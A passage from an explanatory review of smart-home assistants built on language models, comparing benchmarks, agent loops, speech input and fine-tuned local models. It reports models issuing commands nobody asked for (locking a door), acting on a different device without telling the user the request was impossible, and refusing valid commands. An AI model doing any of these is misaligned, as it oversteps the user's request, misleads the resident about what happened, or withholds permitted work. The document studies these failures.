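- unsupported commands: 74.5% + 0.255 × 14.1% ≈ 78%

The combined score on HomeBench's single commands would rise from 39% to 49%, even though the assistant would now fail five out of six valid commands. A model can score well on refusals just because the device is missing from its input.

Missing information does not always lead to a refusal, however. In one test, Masood and colleagues left the device in the prompt but hid the capability that the request needed or marked it as unknown. The correct response was to refuse, which Qwen3.5-4B did for only 12.5% of these requests. The difference may be that the prompt still named the device. Lights often have a brightness setting, for example, so a model can write the usual method name for a light in the registry even if that method isn't listed.

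### Changes that depend on the current state

To make a room 2 degrees cooler, the model has to find the current temperature in the prompt, subtract 2 and check that the result is within the thermostat's range. In the table above, the room was at 21 degrees, and only the largest Qwen model wrote 19. The other two wrote 20 and 18, which are valid settings, so the platform would accept them.

Masood and colleagues tested this with about 200 requests to change a setting by a stated amount. The same change kept the setting within the device's range in one home state and pushed it out of range in another. Qwen3.5-4B got 47.5% right with a prompt alone and 47.0% after training on about 22,000 smart-home requests. Trail, which leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code, got 99.5%. If in-range and out-of-range cases were equally common, a model that did all the arithmetic correctly but never checked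 the range would score 50%, so the low scores could come from bad arithmetic, ignored limits, or both.

HomeBench's worked examples may make relative changes harder. In one, the user asks for 4% more from an aromatherapy diffuser and the answer is `set_intensity(30)`, but the example omits the diffuser's starting level of 26. In another, a dehumidifier goes up by 30% and ends at 10, which is impossible if percentages are points on a scale that starts at zero. A model could learn from these examples that the number in a command need not follow from the home state.

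Qwen2.5-7B got 73.4% of valid single commands right with one example but only 67.0% with four. Li and colleagues suspect a similar cause, which is that the added examples don't include device states.

### Extra and missing commands

An output can be wrong even when every call in it is valid, because it can contain too many calls or too few. Yu and colleagues measured both errors in their system, IoTGPT, and in Sasha and SAGE. They used 97 tasks, a simulated home with 26 devices and four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Their *excessive control rate* is the share of tasks in which the system issued a command that is not in the answer key. Their *insufficient control rate* is the share in which it left out a command that is in the key. A task can count towards both.

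Without stored experience from earlier tasks, IoTGPT issued extra commands in 8 to 21 of the 97 tasks (8.25% to 21.65%), depending on the model. For example, when told "If there's no one at home, save energy", it switched off the appliances, as the answer key required, but also locked the door.

Yu and colleagues point out that some users would want the door locked. Others might be locked out after a few minutes in the garden if the presence sensor detected nobody at home. The request doesn't mention the door, but people often lock up when they leave the house, so a model that plans from general knowledge is likely to include that step.

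Better models do not solve this problem. According to Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to add more steps, which lowered IoTGPT's success rate. IoTGPT's design may also cause some extra commands, because its last stage can add tasks that match the user's preferences, such as locking the windows for someone who cares about security. The excessive control rate therefore counts both unwanted and helpful actions, and a fixed answer key can't separate them.

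Missing commands are easier to judge. Sasha had the highest insufficient control rate, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its handling the whole instruction at once. SAGE plans in smaller steps, but it still left out commands fairly often because errors could build up over its long plans. Jin and colleagues describe another cause in agent loops, "task omission", in which the model spends a long exchange on one command and leaves out the others.

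Given a much shorter request, the Qwen2.5 models switched on the living-room light but did not set it to 40. Software that only checks whether each call is valid cannot detect this omission, because that requires comparing the calls with the request.

### When several devices fit

A device call has to name one room and one device, even if the user did not. Unless the model asks a question or refuses, it fills in whatever seems most likely, which can produce a plausible call that the user didn't want.

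Choosing the wrong device appears to be the main problem in at least one product, Xiaomi Home, which uses a model with 4 billion parameters to interpret all commands. According to *MiCU* (2026), the paper about this model, most of the model's failures are device-priority errors, in which several devices could fit the command and the model picks the wrong one. Format errors are the rarest kind. GPT-4o's many format errors on HomeBench are therefore a poor guide to the errors of a system trained for the task.

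People may also leave out more as they get used to an assistant. In *PEC-Home*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,780 simulated dialogues in which the commands become vaguer over four versions. The first names the bedroom, the air conditioner, the temperature and the time. The second leaves out the room, the third also leaves out the operation and the setting, and the last only asks the assistant to take care of the air conditioner tonight.

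All ten models that Shan and colleagues tested did much worse on the shortened commands than on complete ones. Access to earlier conversations reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. GPT-4o wrote these dialogues based on psychological research into how people shorten references with a familiar partner, so they don't show how quickly people do this with a home assistant.

### Errors from speech recognition

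Most people speak to home assistants rather than type, so transcription can introduce errors before a request reaches the language model. According to *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), a transcription can replace a word with another that sounds the same, put the boundary between two words in the wrong place, or keep every "um" and false start. Some dictation software also has a language model rewrite the request before the assistant receives it.

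The cleanest measurement comes from Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026), in *Audio2Tool*. They gave the same models either the correct text of a command or a transcript by Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. The table shows how often each model chose the right function, in per cent, without counting the values:

| Command | Qwen3 8B, correct text | Qwen3 8B, transcript | Gemma 3 12B, correct text | Gemma 3 12B, transcript |
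|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Open the trunk") | 85.6 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 80.3 |
| With a value ("Set the temperature to 72") | 77.1 | 67.4 | 78.3 | 75.2 |
| Several commands at once | 61.3 | 48.1 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
| Self-correction ("7... wait, make it 8") | 75.2 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 64.2 |

Transcription lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, with the largest losses on commands that were already difficult. The larger Gemma 3 27B chose the right function for 87.9% of direct commands from transcripts, more than either smaller model did with perfect text. Perhaps larger models can guess what a garbled command was meant to be. Most of the commands are for cars rather than homes, and the voices are synthetic with added background noise, so the losses in a home could be quite different.

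*Spoken Function Calling* (2026) reports a similar loss for a larger model. Qwen3-32B fell from 64.0% with correct text to 49.0% with transcripts, mainly because the recogniser misheard proper nouns and numbers. In a home, these words identify devices with nicknames and set temperatures. A misheard nickname may match nothing in the registry, which the software can detect. But if the recogniser hears "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the result is still a valid brightness, so checking the registry won't reveal the mistake.

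Some newer models take audio directly, without a separate speech recogniser, but they still get some spoken requests wrong. *From Text to Voice* (2026) examined requests that models handled correctly as text but not as audio, and found that some of the errors were in choosing the function or deciding whether to call one. Better speech recognition alone may therefore not make models as accurate with audio as they are with text.

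*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on simulated smart-home conversations with synthetic voices, accents and noise. The models received the home's layout and current state as text and the latest request as speech. For the models with openly available weights, at least 46% of the wrong calls were made when the model should have taken no action, for instance because it should have asked a question or the light was already on. Their second most common error was choosing the wrong device. Google's Gemini 2.5 models made fewer errors, most often a wrong value.

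An assistant that never did anything would have left the home in the correct state 71.6% of the time. The best open model did so 60.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%. Chen and colleagues did not run the same requests as text, so their results do not show how many of the models' errors came from mishearing.

They also report that all three Gemini models missed more than 70% of the cases in which the right reply was that something could not be found, and they take this as a sign that even leading models struggle to notice a missing device. But the figure probably measures how often the models fail to report a missing *routine*, a saved automation that the user wants to change or delete. The scoring instructions define the reply that way, and none of the six kinds of interaction in MIST is a request for a missing device.

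## Does it help if the model can query the home and read error messages?

Unlike direct generation, an agent loop lets the model look things up and react to errors. This helps a lot with ambiguous requests and with calls that contain technical mistakes. It helps far less when the model operates a real device that the user did not mean, because that call succeeds and returns no error.

### The same request in both set-ups

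*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test set from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, shows one request handled both ways. The user wants every kitchen light that is off to come on at 70% brightness. The kitchen has four lights, all off, and one is part of a combined fan and light.

With direct generation, the prompt describes every room, device, method and current value in the home. The model replies with eight calls, two per light, and software runs them afterwards.

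In the agent loop, the prompt only lists the rooms and devices, so the model has to find out the rest:

1. It asks which lights are in the kitchen and gets four results.
2. It asks for the methods and current state of each light, which takes four calls. The answer for the combined device shows that the right method is `light.turn_on`, because the fan has a `turn_on` of its own.
3. It switches on the first light, reads that the state has changed from off to on, and sets the brightness. With the other three lights, this takes eight calls.
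4. It tells the user that the lights are on.

That makes 13 tool calls and a closing sentence, compared with a single reply, but the model could correct a mistake along the way. If it had used a method that the combined device doesn't have, the simulated home would have rejected the call and the model could have tried again.

### How SimuHome tests agent loops

SimuHome, the simulated home that Seo and colleagues built on the Matter standard, has 600 test episodes, with 50 feasible and 50 infeasible episodes for each of six kinds of request. The model has to look up the rooms and devices itself. The devices affect temperature, humidity, brightness and air quality, and the simulator can skip ahead to the time of a scheduled command.

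For feasible commands, the simulator compares the final state of the home with the goal. For a complaint such as "it feels too sticky here", it only checks whether the humidity went down. The model must also have looked up the devices in the room, so a lucky guess counts as a failure. For infeasible requests, another language model reads the whole exchange and judges whether the assistant recognised the problem and explained it. This judge votes three times per episode, and its verdicts agreed well with human graders' on a sample of 70 episodes.

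Seo and colleagues tested 18 models, two of which they had trained on solved episodes. The table shows the success rates of three of them, in per cent, with feasible requests before the slash and infeasible ones after it:

| Request | Problem in the infeasible half | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question ("How humid is the kitchen?") | Missing device | 98 / 82 | 96 / 78 | 100 / 94 |
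| Explicit command | Missing device | 84 / 88 | 76 / 72 | 86 / 92 |
| Need ("It feels too sticky here") | Missing device, or device at its limit | 44 / 44 | 60 / 56 | 80 / 50 |
| Command for a set time | Contradictory times | 50 / 12 | 44 / 94 | 60 / 100 |
| Command for when a device finishes | Contradictory times | 46 / 34 | 60 / 76 | 72 / 92 |
| Several devices to coordinate | Impossible deadline | 34 / 32 | 46 / 50 | 56 / 44 |

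Each score comes from 50 episodes, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for scores near 50% and 8 points for scores near 90%. The difference between GPT-5.1's 86% and 92% on explicit commands could therefore be due to chance, but its drop to 50% on infeasible needs is too large to be explained that way.

SimuHome's scores for explicit commands to missing devices are close to the best scores on HomeBench in 2025, where o3-mini refused 88% of unsupported single commands. The tests differ too much to show whether querying the home and reading error messages made refusing easier. SimuHome requires a correct explanation, which is harder than writing HomeBench's `error_input`, but its prompt also includes a warning that users may ask for devices that don't exist and an instruction to check.

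The loop may help more with false refusals, because a lookup shows the model that the device exists. GPT-4o refused 13% of the valid single commands on HomeBench. GPT-4.1 failed on eight of SimuHome's 50 feasible explicit commands, but seven of those failures were device-control errors, and only one was in the category that includes failing to act on a clear request.

### Noticing the problem and acting anyway

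Seo and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's failures on infeasible requests by whether the model had detected the problem:

| Infeasible request | Detected it but responded wrongly | Did not detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 8 | 0 |
| Explicit command | 6 | 0 |
| Need | 23 | 5 |
| Command for a set time | 4 | 40 |
| Command for when a device finishes | 7 | 25 |
| Several devices to coordinate | 2 | 30 |

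GPT-4.1 usually detected when a device was missing or already at its limit. In one episode, the kitchen had no heat pump, so the model ran the one in the living room without telling the user that the request was impossible. Better lookups would not have prevented this forced grounding, because the model already had the correct device list. The prompt also already included an instruction to tell the user when a device does not exist.

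Some of these actions may be less bad than the score suggests. Somebody who complains about a cold kitchen might be glad of some heat from the next room, unlike somebody who asks for the kitchen heat pump by name. This may partly explain why models do so much worse on infeasible needs than on infeasible commands. Seo and colleagues analysed only GPT-4.1's errors, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.1 failed in the same way.

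No tool reports an error when the times in a request contradict each other. If a user says "in eight minutes, which will be 11:25", the model has to look up the time, add eight minutes and compare the result with 11:25. GPT-4.1 missed the contradiction in 40 of 50 episodes, while GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, caught it every time. Reasoning helped less with impossible deadlines, where the model must compare the remaining running times of several machines. GPT-5.1 got only 44% of those right.

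### What a model does with an error message

Models in a loop often get a call wrong at first. Seo and colleagues counted rejected calls for four models and found that in more than 40% of successful explicit-control episodes, the model had recovered from at least one. If that share holds for GPT-4.1, it carried out about half of the feasible commands (0.84 × 0.6) without a rejected call and relied on error messages for the rest of its 84%. However, with direct generation it would have had the methods in its prompt and might have made fewer mistakes.

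The wording of an error message seems to matter little when a model has used the wrong unit or format. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five models on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. The models recovered from these mistakes about 80% of the time, whether the message explained the cause or was only a generic notice. The same was true when they had picked the wrong tool.

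The wording of error messages did matter for other kinds of fault. When agents lacked a permission and the message gave only the cause, they gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. When the message named the login tool, they recovered 53% of the time. In a home, an agent could lack permission because the link between the assistant and a manufacturer's account has expired. Bad advice can be worse than none, since removing an unhelpful terminal command from one message raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points.

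Trying again is enough to fix some failures, such as a lamp briefly losing its connection, but smaller models often don't retry. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The tests used general software tools, so the rates in a home could differ.

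A model may not recover from a fixable mistake even when the error message is clear. In one *SMH-Bench* case, the user wanted to start a water heater. The model found the right device and looked up its method, which required a mode, a water quantity and a temperature, but it sent only the mode. The home rejected the call because of the missing values, and the heater stayed off.

### When the reply is misleading

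After a valid call to the wrong device, the platform reports success, so the model has no reason to look again.

In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recover from choosing the wrong device. They gave 16 models spoken requests in an extended version of SimuHome and required each model to declare which device the user meant before finishing. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the user's goal in 84% of episodes when it had declared the right device, but in only 12% when it had declared the wrong one. No other model for which they report this second figure exceeded 12%, and most stayed below 5%.

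The reply can also be wrong about what happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists four ways, which are easy to translate to a home:

| Failure | What could happen in a home |
|---|---|
| Timeout after the command went out | The lamp comes on, but the confirmation never arrives |
| Delayed visibility | The lamp is on, but the platform still shows it as off |
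| Partial success | Four of five lights respond, and the platform reports no error |
| Stale state | Someone used the wall switch after the model's last lookup |

In the first two cases, retrying can do harm. Repeating "set brightness to 40" is safe because the result is the same. But sending the Toggle command in Matter's On/Off cluster twice leaves the lamp as it was, and repeating "raise the thermostat by 2 degrees" raises it by 4. Retrying is safer if the model sends target values and reads the state again before repeating a command.

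### When the error comes later or never

When a model in SimuHome schedules a command, the tool confirms that it has saved the schedule but doesn't check whether the command will work. The model therefore gets no immediate error message, and it isn't notified if the command fails at the scheduled time. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real devices can change state between scheduling and execution.

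GPT-4.1 succeeded on 84% of feasible commands meant to run immediately but only 34% to 50% of scheduled ones. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 86% of the immediate commands and 56% to 72% of the scheduled ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, also did worse on scheduled commands in Jung and colleagues' test. It achieved the goal in 65% of scheduled episodes and 76% of immediate ones, even though it identified the right device about as often in both (92% and 89%).

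Seo and colleagues see the missing feedback as a key reason for the drop, but their error counts suggest that it explains only part of it. GPT-4.1 failed in 16% of the immediate episodes and 57% of the scheduled ones. Device-control errors, which a rejected call would be most likely to reveal, rose only from 14% to 23% of episodes. Most of the additional failures came from wrong time calculations, poor planning and misread intentions. A command to start the dryer at the wrong time is still valid, so an immediate check of the call would not have caught it.

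Two follow-up experiments with GPT-4.1's 85 failed schedules show what kind of feedback would help:

| Feedback | Failures corrected | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets a prompt to review its schedule every five minutes, and to check the home afterwards | 7 of 85 | 27 to 64 |
| At the scheduled time, the model gets a message that the device is not in the expected state | 52 of 85 | 4 to 7 |

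In the first experiment, the model could inspect everything it needed, but it rarely detected that anything was wrong. Telling it so in one sentence helped far more than letting it check its own work for dozens of steps. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of telling it, because the simulator had access to what the user wanted, which a real platform does not. A real platform could still report that it had rejected a scheduled command. Seo and colleagues suggest another remedy, running the schedule in a fast simulation of the home before saving it.

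Without such measures, residents have to discover the failure themselves. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. People caught roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at its output, while most automated checks showed no problem. This was one system and not a home assistant, but residents would probably notice in the same way that a hall light had failed to come on at six.

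Vague feedback helps less. For feasible needs, Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 try again after a simulated user told it the result was incorrect, and its success rate rose from 44% to 54%. When they instead encouraged it to ask questions, the rate rose to 50%, but it asked in only 10 of the 28 episodes it had originally failed. Both gains are hard to interpret because the original 44% is too low. In nine of the 28 failures, GPT-4.1 had chosen to change the brightness gradually, and the simulator checked the room before the light reached its target.

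### Looking things up or having everything in the prompt

SimuHome has no direct-generation version, so it can't show how much the loop contributes. *SMH-Bench* allows that comparison because it ran 13 models on the same 1,100 tasks with direct generation and with the loop. GPT-5 wrote the tasks, software checked them against the simulated homes, and people reviewed the results. A task counts as correct only if the right devices change and no others do.

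The generation process deliberately avoided rooms and operations that the home doesn't have. The results therefore show how well models use lookups, but not how well they refuse. Here are the success rates of six models, in per cent, with direct generation first and the agent loop second:

| Model | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 → 85.2 | 72.7 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 64.0 |
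| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 → 84.1 | 61.3 → 91.3 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9 → 79.6 | 78.0 → 84.7 | 65.3 → 49.3 |
| GLM-5 | 59.7 → 70.6 | 49.3 → 83.3 | 52.0 → 42.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2 → 64.3 | 47.3 → 69.3 | 25.3 → 36.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 60.7 → 52.0 | 38.7 → 42.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, but the loop raised it by less than two points. Weaker models tended to gain more, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the loop. A strong model can apparently find the relevant details in a long description, so lookups help it little on most tasks.

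Ambiguous requests are the exception, and 12 of the 13 models did better on them in the loop, by 7 to 34 points. For requests such as "the room is too dark" or "I am going to rest for a while", the model has to choose a suitable device or ask a question. Looking up the devices in the room can settle what the user meant or show that several devices would fit.

However, part of the gain may come from the reply format. With direct generation, the model had to label each reply as an action or a question, and many errors were wrong labels. The loop doesn't require this label. More than a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors with direct generation were failed requests, unreadable JSON or empty values in its calls. A better output format might have prevented those without any lookups.

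### Where the loop adds errors

Seven of the 13 models did worse in the loop on automations, such as "turn on the stair lights when someone walks past", and five did better. In one case, a model interpreted the request correctly and inspected one motion sensor after another, but then asked the user to confirm which sensors to use and never created the automation. GPT-5.4 left out the conditions of an automation 44 times in the loop and 26 times with direct generation. A long series of lookups seems to make models more likely to miss the final step.

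Models also make unnecessary calls. Excessive tool use accounted for 29% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors in the loop. In one case, a user wanted a warm and welcoming reception room, with suitable lighting, air conditioning and music. The model found the four lights, then used six more calls to inspect devices one by one. It had adjusted only one light when it exceeded its limit of ten calls. *AdaHome* (2026), which describes an assistant for small models that run in the home, identifies the same weakness in SAGE, whose loop relies on the model to make a series of good decisions and stop at the right time.

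### Larger homes

The homes in *SMH-Bench* come in three sizes. The simple ones have five or six rooms and about as many devices, the medium ones have 35 devices on average, and the complex one has 31 rooms and 135 devices. Success rates fall as the home grows:

| Model and set-up | Simple (%) | Medium (%) | Complex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct generation | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
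| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agent loop | 90.2 | 81.2 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct generation | 79.8 | 62.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agent loop | 85.6 | 68.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct generation | 59.8 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent loop | 70.0 | 62.1 | 53.2 |

The paper's main text reports a fall from 95.3% to 83.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with direct generation. Those numbers are inconsistent with its overall average of 83.5%, but the numbers in the table are consistent with it.

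With the loop, the model no longer has to read about 135 devices at once. The loop reduced the drop for Qwen3.5-9B from 26 points to 17, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, the drop was about the same in both set-ups.

This is probably because some requests take more steps in a large home, as well as being harder to match to a device. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 93% of single commands right in the complex home, compared with 96% in the simple ones. On requests that involve several devices, such as dimming every light above a certain brightness, its score in the loop fell from 95% to 74%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 81% to 14%. A home with 135 devices has far more lights to inspect and adjust, and one mistake fails the whole task, as in HomeBench's mixed requests. A limit on the number of calls would make this worse. All the complex tasks take place in the same home, so the size of the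 drop may depend on that home's layout.

### Spoken requests

Jung and colleagues' test set contains 1,360 synthetic episodes and 272 that they recorded with real people in real rooms. The models receive the sound and a picture or video of the room and can look up everything else. In the simplest group of requests, the user names the device and the room aloud, sometimes with hesitations or background noise. These are the results for that group, in per cent:

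| Model | Right device | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 97.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 93.2 | 76.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 85.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 55.5 | 25.5 |

The best models are about as good as the two people who did the tasks through a similar interface. Mishearing does not appear to be a serious problem here, since Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right device slightly less often when it received a transcript instead of the sound and pictures. Small models have more trouble with the later steps than with identifying the device. MiniCPM-o found the right device 85% of the time but achieved the goal in only 51% of episodes.

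About 29% of the episodes in this group are infeasible, and Jung and colleagues do not report a separate score for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% overall, so it could have scored anywhere from 35% to 100% on infeasible requests. The paper does specify what a correct refusal must contain.

The models do worse when users point at a device or say "my room". Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right device in 76% of requests with a gesture, compared with 97% for people. It did so in 72% of requests that depend on who is speaking. The models often did not use an available tool that would have helped. Some picked a device for "my room" without looking up who was speaking, and some blamed a noise on a likely appliance without checking whether it was running.

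Jung and colleagues then gave the models extra tools for analysing sound and images, along with a short hint after each step about what to look up next. Gemma 4 12B achieved 59% of goals, up from 25%. Qwen3-Omni-Think did slightly better with hints and ordinary tools (54%) than with perfectly accurate tools and no hints (51%). Access to information is therefore not enough if a model doesn't use it at the right time.

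### The cost in time

The extra passes through the model take time, which is a problem for somebody standing in a dark hallway. Seo and colleagues measured the average time per episode in seconds:

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command, feasible | 22.9 | 66.1 | 78.6 |
| Explicit command, missing device | 9.4 | 27.8 | 54.3 |
| Need, feasible | 23.6 | 57.5 | 109.4 |
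| Command for a set time, feasible | 26.6 | 74.0 | 121.1 |
| Command for a set time, contradictory | 12.3 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

The reasoning that let GPT-5.1 catch every contradictory time also made it take well over a minute to carry out an ordinary command. Refusing is usually faster than acting because the model can stop after one or two lookups.

A product could be quicker than this, because SimuHome's prompt allows only one tool call per reply, but many current models can make several at once. The limit matters because many SimuHome requests involve several devices and settings. Without it, the model in the kitchen example could have checked all four lights in one reply and adjusted them in a second.

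A loop can also make up for some of a model's slow reasoning. In *SMH-Bench*, switching off DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning lowered its success rate by 18.3 points with direct generation but by only 7.3 points in the loop. For requests that depend mainly on the current state of the home, a fast model that queries the home may be a better choice than one that reasons at length.

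## Can training make small models that run in the home reliable?

After training on HomeBench, a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on every class of request. A model of that size can run on one graphics card in the home. However, the training and test requests came from the same 100 homes, and tests in altered homes suggest that part of such a gain would be lost in other homes. Training on examples of refusals can also make a model refuse commands that the home supports.

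The main reason to want a local model is privacy. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* that a cloud assistant sends commands, device states and often a user profile to a remote server. If someone asks for a cool living room and the TV at 9 p.m., then locked doors and a comfortable bedroom at 10 p.m., the provider can guess their bedtime. A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails.

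Speed used to be a weak argument for running models in the home. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B took 2.0 seconds per request on a gaming graphics card, while GPT-4o took 1.2 seconds over the internet. By November 2026, Masood and colleagues' trained Qwen3.5-4B answered in about half a second on a workstation graphics card.

### What small models lack

Very small models can barely operate a home. In SimuHome, Llama 3.2 1B failed all 600 episodes, and the 3B version succeeded in no more than 12% of episodes for any type of request.

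Somewhat larger models can follow a clear command but miss what a vague one implies. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B the same vague command and list of devices. GPT-4 named a wide range of relevant devices, but Llama 3 named only the lights and the music player.

A well-designed system around the model doesn't necessarily make up for this. *AdaHome* reports 86.7% accuracy on direct commands with small local models. When Masood and colleagues rebuilt that system around Qwen3.5-4B, it correctly handled 46.9% of HomeBench requests in their original wording, while the same model with a plain prompt handled 78.8%. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, and HomeBench also includes unsupported and mixed requests, but the result is a reason to be careful with scores from only the developers' own test.

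### Adding examples to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. They added one example from each of HomeBench's five classes in turn, starting with a valid single command and ending with several unsupported ones.

The first example sharply raised the score on valid single commands, but the score had fallen again by the fourth. The fifth raised the F1 on requests whose commands are all unsupported from 6.3% to only 12.7%. The model also got worse at unsupported single commands with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Gemma2-9B showed the same pattern. Because each added example introduced a new class, the experiment can't show whether the number of examples or their content caused the decline.

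Li and colleagues blame the missing device states, and the second example shows how leaving them out could do harm. It answers the request "Turn on the light in the living room" with `error_input`, but includes no device list to justify the refusal. The code they print for building a living room always includes a light, so the example may teach the model to refuse an ordinary command.

### Fine-tuning on HomeBench

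Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 138,917 HomeBench training requests with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

Most scores rose above 80%, and the gains levelled off after one pass through the data. But exact match stayed below 70% on requests with several valid commands and on mixed requests. For mixed requests, that was still a large improvement, since the model had got only 0.5% right with four examples. By the formula used earlier for long requests, 70% on mixed requests would mean getting about 94% of individual commands right (0.944^6.2 ≈ 0.70). The remaining errors were mostly missed context and false refusals, which GPT-4o also made.

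Li and colleagues tested the model on beds and pet feeders, which they describe as unseen in training, and it did about as well as on the normal test set. This is encouraging, but the requests probably resembled the training data in other ways. Pet feeders also may not have been new, because the printed living-room code includes them, although the list of 15 device types does not.

Fine-tuning also helps with natural phrasing. Masood and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 22,000 requests, most of them reworded by GPT-5, and tested it on others reworded the same way:

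| Wording | Prompt only, exact match (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.8 | 99.8 |
| Colloquial, all details given | 42.4 | 91.3 |
| Device not named | 44.2 | 86.5 |
| Only the goal | 19.6 | 77.1 |

The gain in the second row is the most useful. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a model can learn from the training data which action the answer key accepts for each complaint without getting better at guessing what a resident wants.

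### Learning from successful runs

An agent loop requires different training data, because the model has to learn when to look things up as well as what to write. Seo and colleagues collected 204 episodes that GPT-5.1 had solved, 17 for each type of feasible and infeasible request. They then fine-tuned Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-32B on these runs. (Qwen3-32B is much too large for most home computers.) The table shows success rates before and after, in per cent:

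| Request | Gemma3-4B, feasible | Gemma3-4B, infeasible | Qwen3-32B, feasible | Qwen3-32B, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 44 → 52 | 32 → 58 | 82 → 82 | 66 → 88 |
| Explicit command | 28 → 24 | 8 → 30 | 52 → 58 | 68 → 74 |
| Need | 12 → 22 | 10 → 18 | 62 → 64 | 30 → 32 |
| Command for a set time | 0 → 4 | 0 → 2 | 18 → 26 | 14 → 32 |
| Command for when a device finishes | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 14 → 20 | 8 → 10 |
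| Several devices to coordinate | 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 16 → 12 | 6 → 14 |

On average, both models gained nine or ten points on infeasible requests and about three on feasible ones. Gemma's drop from 28% to 24% on feasible commands is a difference of only two episodes and could easily be chance, while its rise from 8% to 30% on infeasible commands is a difference of 11. Even so, a model that correctly reports a missing device only 30% of the time is far from ready for home use.

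Seo and colleagues explain that declining an unsupported request follows the same pattern every time. If a user asks for an air purifier that the bedroom doesn't have, the model lists the bedroom's devices, finds no air purifier and tells the user. Only the names change from one episode to the next, so a model can learn the procedure from a few examples.

Scheduling has no such fixed answer. In one episode, the user wants the air purifier to start 20 minutes after the washer finishes. The washer has 59 minutes left, so the model must schedule the command for 79 minutes from now, with the right device and fan speed. Copying 79 from a solved episode would not help in the next one, where the washer has a different time left.

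The explanation fits requests for missing devices best. Qwen3-32B barely improved on infeasible needs, or on contradictory times that depend on when a device finishes. To decline those requests, the model first has to work out whether the devices are at their limits or when a device such as a washer will stop. The models easily learned to decline when a simple lookup was enough.

### Learning which devices are relevant

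Huang and colleagues trained a local assistant, HomeLLaMA, to connect vague commands with devices. Their first attempt used existing data from users' configurations on a smart-home platform, and it improved the model's choice of devices by less than 10%. They suspected that such data does not transfer well between homes with different devices.

So they left particular homes out of the training data. Starting from 90 popular commands, GPT-4 wrote new ones for other situations and in other styles, then labelled each with every relevant device from a list of 39. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the resulting 14,000 pairs. In use, the model works in two steps:

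1. It lists the devices that would be relevant in a home that had nearly everything.
2. It keeps only those that the actual home has, and makes a plan with them.

The second step should remove any missing device. But the same language model does the matching, so it can still make a mistake that comparing two lists in ordinary code would avoid.

HomeLLaMA chose devices about as well as GPT-3.5 and better than two other local assistants, but worse than assistants using GPT-4. Its score was 0.51 to 0.55, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The score is calculated as

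(relevant devices named − irrelevant devices named) ÷ all devices named

A score of 0.55 therefore means that about 78% of the devices it named were relevant. The formula does not penalise omissions, so a reply that names only the lights scores a perfect 1 even when the blinds and the music player are also relevant. This is an odd choice, because the training was meant to fix the problem of short lists. All 100 test commands are also set in the fully equipped home, so the score does not measure how HomeLLaMA handles missing devices.

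HomeLLaMA used less than 16 GB of graphics memory and took slightly longer than the cloud assistants' average of about five seconds. If a user rejects its plan, it can ask permission to consult a cloud model. If the user agrees, it removes personal details and hides the command among several invented ones. This protects privacy better than sending everything, but the use of a cloud model as a backup shows that Huang and colleagues did not expect the small model to be good enough on its own.

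### Teaching a model not to act

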